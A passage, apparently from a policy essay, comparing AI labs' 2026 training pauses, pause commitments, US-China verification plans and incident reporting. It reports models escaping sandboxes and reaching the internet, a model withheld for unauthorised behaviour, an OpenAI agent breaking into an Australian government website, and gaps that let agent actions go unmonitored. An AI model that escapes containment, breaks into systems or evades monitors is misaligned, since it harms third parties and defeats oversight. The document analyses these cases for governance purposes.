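Anthropic has since given investors such a warning. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that the company filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. In the section on risks, Anthropic said it had recently delayed training a new base model for more than a month, and that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. The blog objects that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a risk and, after selling its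 shares, to everyone else as leadership on safety. But the lists ask for this kind of disclosure, and anyone who bought shares on 19 November could have read it first.

Bowman also asks for tactical preparation, so that a company can stop quickly without technical or logistical trouble. OpenAI learned in July how much work this takes. After the attack on Hugging Face, it halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff then reviewed the jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some could restart under new controls, but others needed further changes. If OpenAI had already sorted its jobs by what they could reach and prepared stricter environments for them, the stop would have disrupted less research.

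The hardest preparation is agreeing on what would justify a pause. Hobbhahn doubted that any company could build the safety culture he wanted in the time available. If he had to choose one part of it, he said, leaders should agree on what evidence would make them stop, and should actively look for that evidence. They should also treat employees who point out flaws as helpful. A usable agreement would specify the evidence, what stops and who decides when the pause ends. For example, if two independent audits found a model hiding its aims, all training that builds on the model would stop, and only the board could restart it.

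Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say what evidence would change the company's view.

### The case for promising in public

The main reason to publish the agreement, rather than keep it private, is that employees, customers and journalists can then see when the company's leaders break it. Leaders who must decide in the middle of a race, with a finished model and a rival close behind, will find good reasons to continue.

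A public promise can also spread to other companies. Karnofsky imagined several leading companies adopting his standard, some from good intentions and others because they expected regulation or wanted good publicity, until a company that refused would look odd. He admitted that the standard would be "squishy". A company could choose a lenient auditor or follow the letter of the rule while violating its spirit, and if it abandoned the standard, the only penalty would be having to disclose the decision. He still thought the standard would make releasing an unsafe model more painful and create a large financial reward for anyone who found a good approach to alignment.

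His model was campaigning for farm animal welfare. In July 2025 he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin how campaigners funded by the organisation he then led had asked food companies to promise to sell only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters could be enough to get a promise, and companies kept perhaps half or more of their promises. He expected similar pressure to work on AI companies, but only for measures that are cheap for the company. A supermarket that changes its egg supplier stays in business, whereas a developer that stops training for an unknown period might not. The egg campaign is therefore good evidence that pressure can bring in modest safeguards, but poor evidence that it can bring about pauses.

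### Stopping alone

The main objection to a unilateral pause is that it lets companies that care less about safety take the lead. Karnofsky took this seriously in 2023, but he hoped that careless companies would struggle to recruit. By 2025 he thought a pause could instead help rivals recruit. If Anthropic slowed down, he told Wiblin, its rivals would think "This is awesome!", because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work at the frontier.

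Karnofsky thinks, as he had argued in 2023, that most AI developers do not share his fears and would carry on at full speed whatever Anthropic did. He thinks almost nothing about AI fits the common picture of a race in which every company would prefer to go slowly but speeds up for fear of the others. In that kind of race, a company that stopped would remove some of the pressure, and an agreement could let them all slow down. Wiblin asked whether rivals might still relax a little if one of about five leading companies dropped out. Karnofsky answered that progress would slow, mainly because fewer people would be working on it. He expected only a slight slowing even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, and thought the overall effect would be bad.

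This is a strong argument against leaving the race. It is weaker against a pause shorter than the company's lead, since the company would resume while still ahead. It is weaker still if the company publishes the evidence that made it pause, because rivals and governments can then act on it. Karnofsky was also describing the attitudes of July 2025. By November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for limits on the pace of development. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic in 2025 and acknowledged in the interview that he was not neutral.

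### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

When Bowman wrote his checklist, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still included a promise to pause. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

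Karnofsky's argument can be used to defend the change. If two developers are equally advanced and the more careful one pauses for six weeks, the other reaches the next stage six weeks earlier, with whatever safeguards it has, and the careful one has to work on the problem while behind.

The drawback is that the promise lapses when developers are closest together, and so most tempted to skip safeguards. Since the top place on Epoch AI's index changes hands so often, a company might hardly ever have a lead it considered significant. The company would also judge what counts as significant, so a sceptic in charge of the policy could decide every time that the lead was too small. The policy would therefore fail Bowman's test, which requires a policy to work in a sceptic's hands. Tech Trenches made a similar complaint in June about an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling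 it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

Nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next large training run, while OpenAI was level with it on Epoch's index. The company did more than its written policy required, which is reassuring about the people who made the decision. But it also means that outsiders can no longer learn much from the policy about what the company will do next time.

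### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI stopped or delayed work several times in 2026. The table lists the clearest cases from July onwards.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run; many jobs involving Astra | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run and many Astra jobs | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |
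| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited access to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October without internet access |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Internal tests and researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | One release | No release followed | GPT-6.2 Astra launched on 17 November |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident; a higher standard for security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic will decide in January whether to wait longer |

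In August, OpenAI said that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued, and that OpenAI was using them to check its safeguards before starting the largest run. The expanded monitoring is permanent, and OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

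The evidence that led to this pause was partly agreed in advance, as Hobbhahn had wanted, because the threshold for hacking ability came from OpenAI's published framework. The rest came from an attack that nobody had planned for. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, so its leaders were deciding what to stop and revising their rules for stopping in the same weeks. OpenAI also had evidence from a new model built for long tasks. It wrote in a July post that earlier models gave up when they met the limits of their sandbox, while this one often kept looking for a way out. A rule that stopped work whenever a model repeatedly tried to escape would have applied to this model.

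In September, about a month after OpenAI announced its August improvements, a model escaped again, this time through a configuration error. OpenAI's second pause was shorter but covered more, since it included the company's own use of its frontier models. According to the Chinese business news report *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026), OpenAI later said that this pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the pause began. It must have prepared the launch well beforehand, so the timing does not show that Anthropic took advantage of the pause, but it does show that a rival's releases continued while OpenAI paused.

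During its 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting. It said its testers had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than saying there was no route.

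The lists cover when to stop in much more detail than when to start again. Bowman's condition for restarting is adequate safeguards, and he makes the company's board responsible for signing off on high-stakes decisions, ideally by deferring to competent outside organisations. Karnofsky's standard required reputable outsiders to test the security first. OpenAI restarted too soon by that standard, since the tests it described were its own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research had reported several new vulnerabilities from a separate review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards,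 but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. This is the clearest case of a behavioural test stopping a product. It was also among the cheapest kinds of pause, because OpenAI could keep selling the earlier Astra and a successor was on the market seven weeks later. By Amodei's account, relayed by Tech Trenches, Anthropic had earlier held back its Mythos model for longer, from February to June, and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

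**Anthropic's delayed training run.** Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns general abilities from a large amount of data. Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed pretraining to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had forced the decision. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

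This comes closer to what Bowman wanted than anything OpenAI did, because Anthropic stopped before an accident and left the end date open. The company also used the time for preparation:

- It moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).
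- It began to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models.
- It fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, and postponed the full internal use of one frontier model, as UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports.

Postponing internal use matters because it can slow a model's contribution to its own successor. A LessWrong reader argued that headlines about the delay left out these other burdensome steps.

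The delay was only partial, however. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, and that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The blog accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's six employees inside the company might be able to confirm the dates if their access covers training schedules.

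Investors took the news calmly. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though Tech Trenches cautions that the company was joining an index that day, which forced some funds to buy. The six-week delay did not do the financial damage Bowman feared, but it was a mild test. A company would learn much more about whether it had prepared well enough if it had to tell investors that it did not know when training could resume, or that it was withdrawing its main product.

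### Calls for a slower pace

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great and safe development is possible. But he wants developers to slow down enough to steer its development, and in September he proposed that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together.

His November essay adds a proposal that developers be required to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The wait would give people time to study the model and prevent it from building its successor as soon as it was finished. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Anthropic is voluntarily trying 14 days, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe to use internally.

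The effect of the wait depends on how often a company finishes a new model. If it finishes one every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves the newest model available for capabilities research 88% of the time, and a 75-day wait leaves it available less than 38% of the time. If AI shortened the cycle to 30 days, a 14-day wait would take up almost half of it, and a 60-day wait would outlast it, so the newest model could never help to build its immediate successor. The rule would interfere little with present research but a great deal with the runaway research that worries Bowman and Greenblatt.

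The exemption for safety work fits Hobbhahn's wish that companies use every new capability for safety first, for instance to strengthen their own defences. It is also the easiest part to abuse. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides where safety research ends and capabilities research begins. The two are hard to separate in scalable oversight, for example, because a better way to supervise a model on hard tasks makes the model safer to rely on and usually more capable.

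OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. It suggested a ceiling on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. According to Yicai, the company said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and lose human control over the future. OpenAI's ceiling would limit a model's ability, however slowly a company reached it, whereas Amodei's wait limits only how soon a model can contribute to the next one.

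Employees of frontier AI companies have also published an open letter on pacing. Mowshowitz, who had written about the letter earlier, complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's steps go in the right direction but not nearly far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about an agreement. If negotiations fail and China is determined to race, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they can without losing. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, but he thinks reducing the risk that far would take many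 years. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a domestic slowdown could gain about a year at most before China caught up. That would be enough only if alignment is much closer to being solved than Lifland believes.

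## What developers are told to do with governments

A slowdown lasting years, like the one Lifland wants, needs governments because no company can hold back its rivals. Other authors leave nearly every decision to the companies, and a few would give states the power to stop AI development altogether. Giving the state a larger role might make its help last longer, but it also makes the plan depend more on choices that developers do not make.

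### Leaving most decisions with the companies

In February 2023 Karnofsky was lukewarm about AI companies raising governments' awareness of AI. Such caution is reasonable, because an official who hears that AI will soon be enormously powerful may decide that the country should build it faster, and a company profits from making its own technology sound important. Companies also had little to ask governments for at the time, since nobody had tried out standards that a law could copy. In his playbook that June, Karnofsky suggested that governments might later copy the companies' standards and enforce them abroad.

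Waiting is a problem because governments need time to prepare too. If officials first hear about a danger when a developer needs a law or a diplomatic agreement within weeks, they will have no staff who can judge the developer's claims.

Hobbhahn gave the state one large job, guarding the leading project. He assumed no major new law, which suits his purpose because a company cannot count on one. But a government that protects a project will want a say in it. Officials who put a data centre under military protection have already decided that it matters to national security, and they are unlikely to let the company's executives alone decide what the next model does. Hobbhahn's two layers of technical and organisational measures do not prepare a company to discuss those decisions with the government.

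The commenter who answered Hobbhahn with a government-centred list gave several reasons to expect surprises. The administration was new, Trump was harder to predict than most presidents, and nobody knew whether AI would cause real incidents or how persuasive demonstrations would be. Within two years, AI agents had broken into several organisations and Trump had signed an accord with six technology companies. Preparing briefings and draft proposals would have been useful in either case, since officials who act suddenly use whatever is ready. The list was only a sketch, though, and Hobbhahn said he would love to see a fuller version that relied mainly on governance.

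### Handing over the largest decisions

Bowman asks more of companies as AI improves. Before transformative AI, he wants them to work with governments on outside defences, for example by making critical infrastructure harder to hack. He thinks the whole field is very unlikely to keep risks such as widely available hacking tools under control indefinitely. Stronger defences can also support a safety case, because they block some of the ways an AI failure could cause harm. He writes that Anthropic does not have the expertise, authority or legitimacy to act alone on wider disruption, such as changes in the job market. He wants democratically legitimate institutions to make the largest decisions at later stages.

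The legitimacy argument for handing control to a government is strong, since a company's board does not answer to the people who would bear the risk. But a handover does not remove the need for a plan, as Greenblatt pointed out in his reply to Bowman. If a government department took charge of a frontier model and had a few days to decide whether to allow training of its successor, it would ask the company's safety lead, whose checklist would not cover that decision because it ended with the handover.

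A developer that expects this also has to plan the government's part, including how long to delay, what to offer rival countries and what conditions would be safe enough to stop at. Greenblatt's own proposal, an American-led block on superhuman AI, covers these points more fully than Bowman's does. It also requires a government that can detect a secret foreign project and is willing to confront the country behind it.

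### A joint regime with China

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China regulate AI together. The authors designed the agreement to be "trustless", so that each country would be safe even if the other cheated as much as it could. *Introducing Plan A* describes how it would work:

1. **Control new chips.** Few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them, and all are in the United States, China or countries that depend closely on them. The two governments order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they do.
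2. **Find the existing chips.** Most are in data centres the size of small cities that use a whole power plant's electricity. The sales records of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC help to trace the rest.
3. **Move the chips to licensed data centres.** Each country's auditors can inspect the other's sites, where monitoring equipment shows what the chips are doing. Alexander thinks the equipment would take one to two years to get ready.
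4. **Set a shared ceiling on capability.** Existing companies go on training and selling models inside the monitored sites. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate and at the same time, and people everywhere can use the resulting models.

In the mid-2030s the two countries cap AI capabilities at about the level of the most gifted people. They do not assume that these models are aligned. The sites' connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do. Millions to billions of copies then work on alignment and other problems for several years before anyone builds a superintelligence.

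Plan A would also end most secrecy about frontier research. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists "total research transparency" among four principles. Frontier training centres would publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while centres that serve customers would stay private. Bowman wants companies to protect this kind of finding. The two recommendations fit different circumstances, since secrecy protects a lead and under Plan A nobody is trying to keep one. But a company that published its methods before any agreement existed would be giving them to its rivals, and could not take them back if the talks failed.

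The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, so the agreement has to remain safe even if a country hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. In the scenario's branch where China cheats, the hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million, of which roughly half are used for AI research, so the hidden project has about one two-hundredth of the legal effort's computing power. The AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

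This estimate sets the timetable for the whole plan, because the two countries have to finish their alignment work before a hidden project could succeed. Suppose the hidden project would need 12 years, and that its speed is proportional to its computing power. If inspectors found only 95% of the chips, the project would have 3.3 times as many chips and would need less than four years. The true relationship is probably less simple, but the example shows how much the timetable depends on finding nearly all the chips. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

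They have two further reasons to hurry. Alexander points out that arms agreements tend to fail, as when the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026. Chips and training methods also keep improving, so an AI that needs a huge data centre today might one day need only a university's computers. Inspectors could not then find every such machine, so no agreement of this kind would work.

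*AI 2040* suggests that China might accept an agreement that enforces a tie with the United States, because China also fears losing control of AI and is behind, so a tie would be an improvement. The agreement would be hard to sell in Washington because the United States would be giving up its lead. *AI 2040* avoids this problem by assuming that America makes only good choices.

Not all developers want an enforced tie either. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. It argues that Chinese developers have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in American export controls and copying from American models on a large scale. Tighter controls might make China more interested in a tie, or they might convince its leaders that America would never accept one. A company that lobbies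 for tighter controls and also hopes for an agreement needs to explain to both governments when the controls would end.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the agreement still requires a great deal of trust. Each country has to believe the other's first declaration of its computing power, rely on the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and accept that the other side will not use inspections to spy. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Alexander's estimate of one to two years therefore looks optimistic unless governments spend much more on the work.

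Inspection also cannot settle a disagreement about what the rules mean. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* gives an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after release. Such AI could be very profitable, but the safety cases of the time rely on studying a model before people use it, and a model that keeps learning could gain dangerous abilities afterwards. Everyone can see the research, so no one is cheating, but the two governments disagree about whether to allow it. The post criticizes *AI 2040* for proposing no procedure for deciding. A real agreement would need something like a joint court or a rule that doubtful research waits until both sides consent.

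*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario implausible because he does not believe that superintelligence implies near-omnipotence. Mowshowitz answers that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose Plan A. He also quotes Greenblatt, who argues that the plan would still do much good if governments carried it out partly or badly, because verification and very strong transparency would "go pretty far" by themselves.

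Verification equipment is therefore useful to build even if the full agreement never happens. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the American government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. A developer could help by letting engineers test monitoring equipment in one of its data centres, which would reveal practical problems years before inspections began.

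### The ability to halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, want governments to be able to halt AI development. They propose an agreement, again led by the United States and China, that would stop dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. People could keep using current, safe AI. Governments would cap the total computation used to train a model, track AI chips, check what they are used for, and restrict research that brings superintelligence closer.

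Many of the mechanisms are the same as in Plan A. The disagreement is over what to do once they work, and it comes from different views of alignment. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks people who use AI for alignment research are likely to converge on wrong answers, so years of automated research under a ceiling would produce false confidence. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be to back away from building superintelligence with anything like modern methods. He still thinks trying Plan A could help, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

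Plan A argues that a halt would be unstable. Governments would have to keep renewing their support for it, with fewer benefits to show their citizens than under an agreement that lets AI improve. A long halt also gives cheats more time. A hidden project that needs 12 years to overtake the legal models would not succeed before a 10-year agreement ended, but it would succeed during a 30-year halt unless inspectors found it or the halt removed the chips it needs.

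Restricting research is the other difficulty. Companies already struggle to keep ideas from spreading beyond their own staff. A government would have to do this for a whole scientific field, with penalties for publishing. Many people who accept limits on data centres would object to that.

Plan A and a halt both require a developer to have an accurate record of its chips, sites that inspectors can enter and a way to prove what a training run is doing. A developer could put all of these in place before deciding which it prefers.

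### What governments have set up

On 29 September 2026 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the companies and officials agreed that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day.

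Karnofsky's 2023 picture is closer to this than any later proposal is. The companies set the standards, choose the auditors and report to their own boards, while the government brings them together and publishes the deadlines. The accord has no legal force, and it would not pass Bowman's LeCun Test, because a sceptic could sign it and hire an undemanding auditor. It may still matter in court, since *What's In A Name* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

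On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The firm thinks the order changes little for now. But it also requires officials to draft a new legal definition, which could change which technologies existing laws cover if Congress adopted it. The new wording is awkward for anyone who wants a treaty against superintelligence, since the American government now uses the word for ordinary AI.

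Trump and Xi Jinping agreed the same month to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says a hotline might help because, if stray AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American systems, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. But the fund manager Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would answer at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk, and he considered an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The channel could become a first step towards Plan A, and would be useful even if Plan A never happened.

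The European Union has taken more power over developers than the United States has. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models and can test the models. If a model poses a serious risk, the Commission can order the company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. These powers let an outside body overrule developers, an arrangement Bowman hoped they would accept voluntarily.

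The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened. These duties cover only what each law defines as an incident. The European definition focuses on outcomes such as deaths, serious damage or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent breaks into a website and takes only harmless statistics, the incident may not qualify, even though the developer never intended the agent to do this.

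### The Medicare portal

An incident of this kind happened in Australia in the early hours of 19 June 2026. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine *Information Age*, describes the events using emails and text messages that a minister later tabled in parliament.

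- **By 12 August,** OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach while reviewing billions of earlier agent runs.
- **On 10 September,** OpenAI emailed a public address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs about security flaws.
- **On 11 September,** almost 36 hours later, the agency's staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox.
- **On 15 September,** they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, told Australia's digital intelligence agency and took the site offline.
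- **On 19 September,** the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it.

OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it. The government then took nine days to tell its own leaders. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had given notice in an unacceptable way, according to WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The direct harm was small, since the site held combined figures on health spending and the government found the agent had seen no personal information.

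Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He explained that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He said OpenAI had since learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He added that the company would immediately notify anyone affected in future (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

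The table applies each set of advice to this case.

| Source of the advice | What would have helped | What would still have been missing |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, February 2023 | Little, since he was discussing general awareness of AI | Any rule for telling a government that a model has broken into its systems |
| Hobbhahn | Monitors that might have stopped the agent in June | A role for any government except the American one |
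| Bowman | Work with governments on outside defences; a policy under which failures are visible | A deadline, and a named person to tell |
| *Bare Minimum Mitigations* | A duty to warn governments promptly | Coverage of this case, because the duty applies only to potentially catastrophic risks |
| The government-centred reply to Hobbhahn | People with practice in explaining misalignment to senior officials | Contacts outside the United States |
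| Plan A | Inspectors at the data centre, and a forum that includes other countries | A check on what agents do to outside websites |
| MIRI's halt | A limit on stronger models | Protection from existing models, which could already break in |

The commenter who replied to Hobbhahn came closest to naming what OpenAI lacked. Its engineers understood the flaw and offered to brief the agency, but they sent the news to an inbox meant for the public. The staff who received it repair websites, and they treated it as a website problem. Their first formal briefing to the minister said the breach had no regulatory implications. The AI Safety Institute, which might have asked why the agent ignored its limits, was among the last to hear.

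Telling a government also doesn't guarantee that the public will find out. On 18 September the agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. Bowman wanted a company's failures to be visible, but officials facing embarrassing headlines may be as reluctant as the company to publicize them. OpenAI now says it will publish incidents that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Counting from 12 August, the 12-day limit would have expired on 28 August, almost two weeks before the email.

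OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome mandatory incident reporting and conceded that reporting is currently voluntary, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which relays Reuters. On 10 November Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). European and American definitions could miss misaligned behaviour.

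The government also plans a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that do not notify it quickly or that refuse independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports a further proposal for a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop.

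A reporting deadline alone would leave a gap that this offence could help to close. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI found it by searching its own records, work that now costs it more than $500,000 a day and uses about 7,000 chips. If the deadline runs only from when a company learns of a breach, a developer could avoid reporting by never searching its records.

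## How lists by lab staff and by independent researchers compare

Each set of advice in the Medicare comparison left a different gap, possibly because the authors had different jobs. Bowman works for a frontier developer, and Hobbhahn for an organisation that tests developers' models. Karnofsky worked for a grantmaker when he wrote his lists and joined Anthropic two years later. If a list mostly reflects the interests of its author's employer, readers should discount the parts that suit the employer, but if it mostly reflects the author's beliefs about time, money and politics, they can check those beliefs directly.

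### Eleven demands in five documents

This section compares two texts by Karnofsky, the lists by Bowman and Hobbhahn, and *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, the joint paper from the two-day workshop. Karnofsky's texts are his February 2023 essay *What AI companies can do today to help*, in which he was lukewarm about alerting governments, and his June 2023 playbook.

The table labels a demand "central" if the author makes it a goal or a main measure in its own right, "mentioned" if it comes up only inside another item, as an assumption or as an open question, and "absent" if the author does not raise it. For *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, only its four recommendations count. The table omits Google DeepMind's strategy, which is a research programme, and *AI 2040*, which is mainly a plan for governments.

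| Demand | Karnofsky, February 2023 | Karnofsky, June 2023 | Bowman, September 2024 | Hobbhahn, January 2025 | *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier position | Central | Central | Central | Absent | Absent |
| Security | Central | Central | Central | Central | Central |
| Automated safety research | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Central | Mentioned |
| Monitoring of models | Absent | Absent | Central | Central | Central |
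| Safety cases | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Readiness to pause | Mentioned | Central | Central | Mentioned | Absent |
| Dealings with governments | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central |
| AI welfare | Absent | Absent | Central | Absent | Absent |
| Resilience of society | Mentioned, with doubts | Absent | Central | Absent | Absent |
| Abuse of power by insiders | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
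| Safety culture | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned | Central | Absent |

Security is the only demand central to all five lists, and preventing abuse of power by insiders is the only one central to none. Bowman's list is the broadest, with eight central demands, compared with four in Hobbhahn's.

Some of the entries were hard to classify. Karnofsky's February essay lists when a company would stop training more powerful models as one of several questions to discuss, so readiness to pause counts only as mentioned. Bowman says that handing the largest decisions to legitimate institutions should be the main objective of his third chapter, but he lists no goal for it. Karnofsky uses "monitoring" to mean checking whether companies and countries obey safety standards, so both his columns are blank in the row about watching models.

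Some lists are broader partly because they are longer. Bowman listed 25 goals, which left room for subjects that a shorter list had to drop. Hobbhahn wrote that a great plan would contain a third, fourth and fifth layer that he did not mention, so he may not have rejected the demands his post leaves out.

A more serious weakness is that Bowman is the only author in the table who wrote alone while employed by a frontier developer. Any contrast between his list and the others could come from his own opinions, which not all his colleagues shared. Outsiders also cannot compare his list with any that stayed internal.

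The authors also read and advised one another. Hobbhahn cites Bowman and Karnofsky, and thanks Greenblatt, Shlegeris and Joshua Clymer, the lead author of *Safety Cases*, for comments. Bowman says most of his ideas originated outside Anthropic. Their agreement on security is therefore weaker evidence than five separate judgments would be.

### AI welfare and society's defences

Among these writers, only Bowman asks for anything on behalf of the AI systems themselves, and he gives AI welfare two of his 25 goals. Before transformative AI arrives, he wants a small programme to form a defensible first view, take easy steps that look good under many ethical outlooks, and cautiously try out formal policies. Once models begin to qualify as transformative, he wants AI welfare to become a major priority. By then a company could be running a great many copies of a system that is comparable in size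 to the human brain and somewhat similar in structure. The copies would have plans and social relationships with people, and would at least act as though they had preferences and emotions. He thinks it would be hard to rule out with confidence that they were conscious, though he does not claim that they would be.

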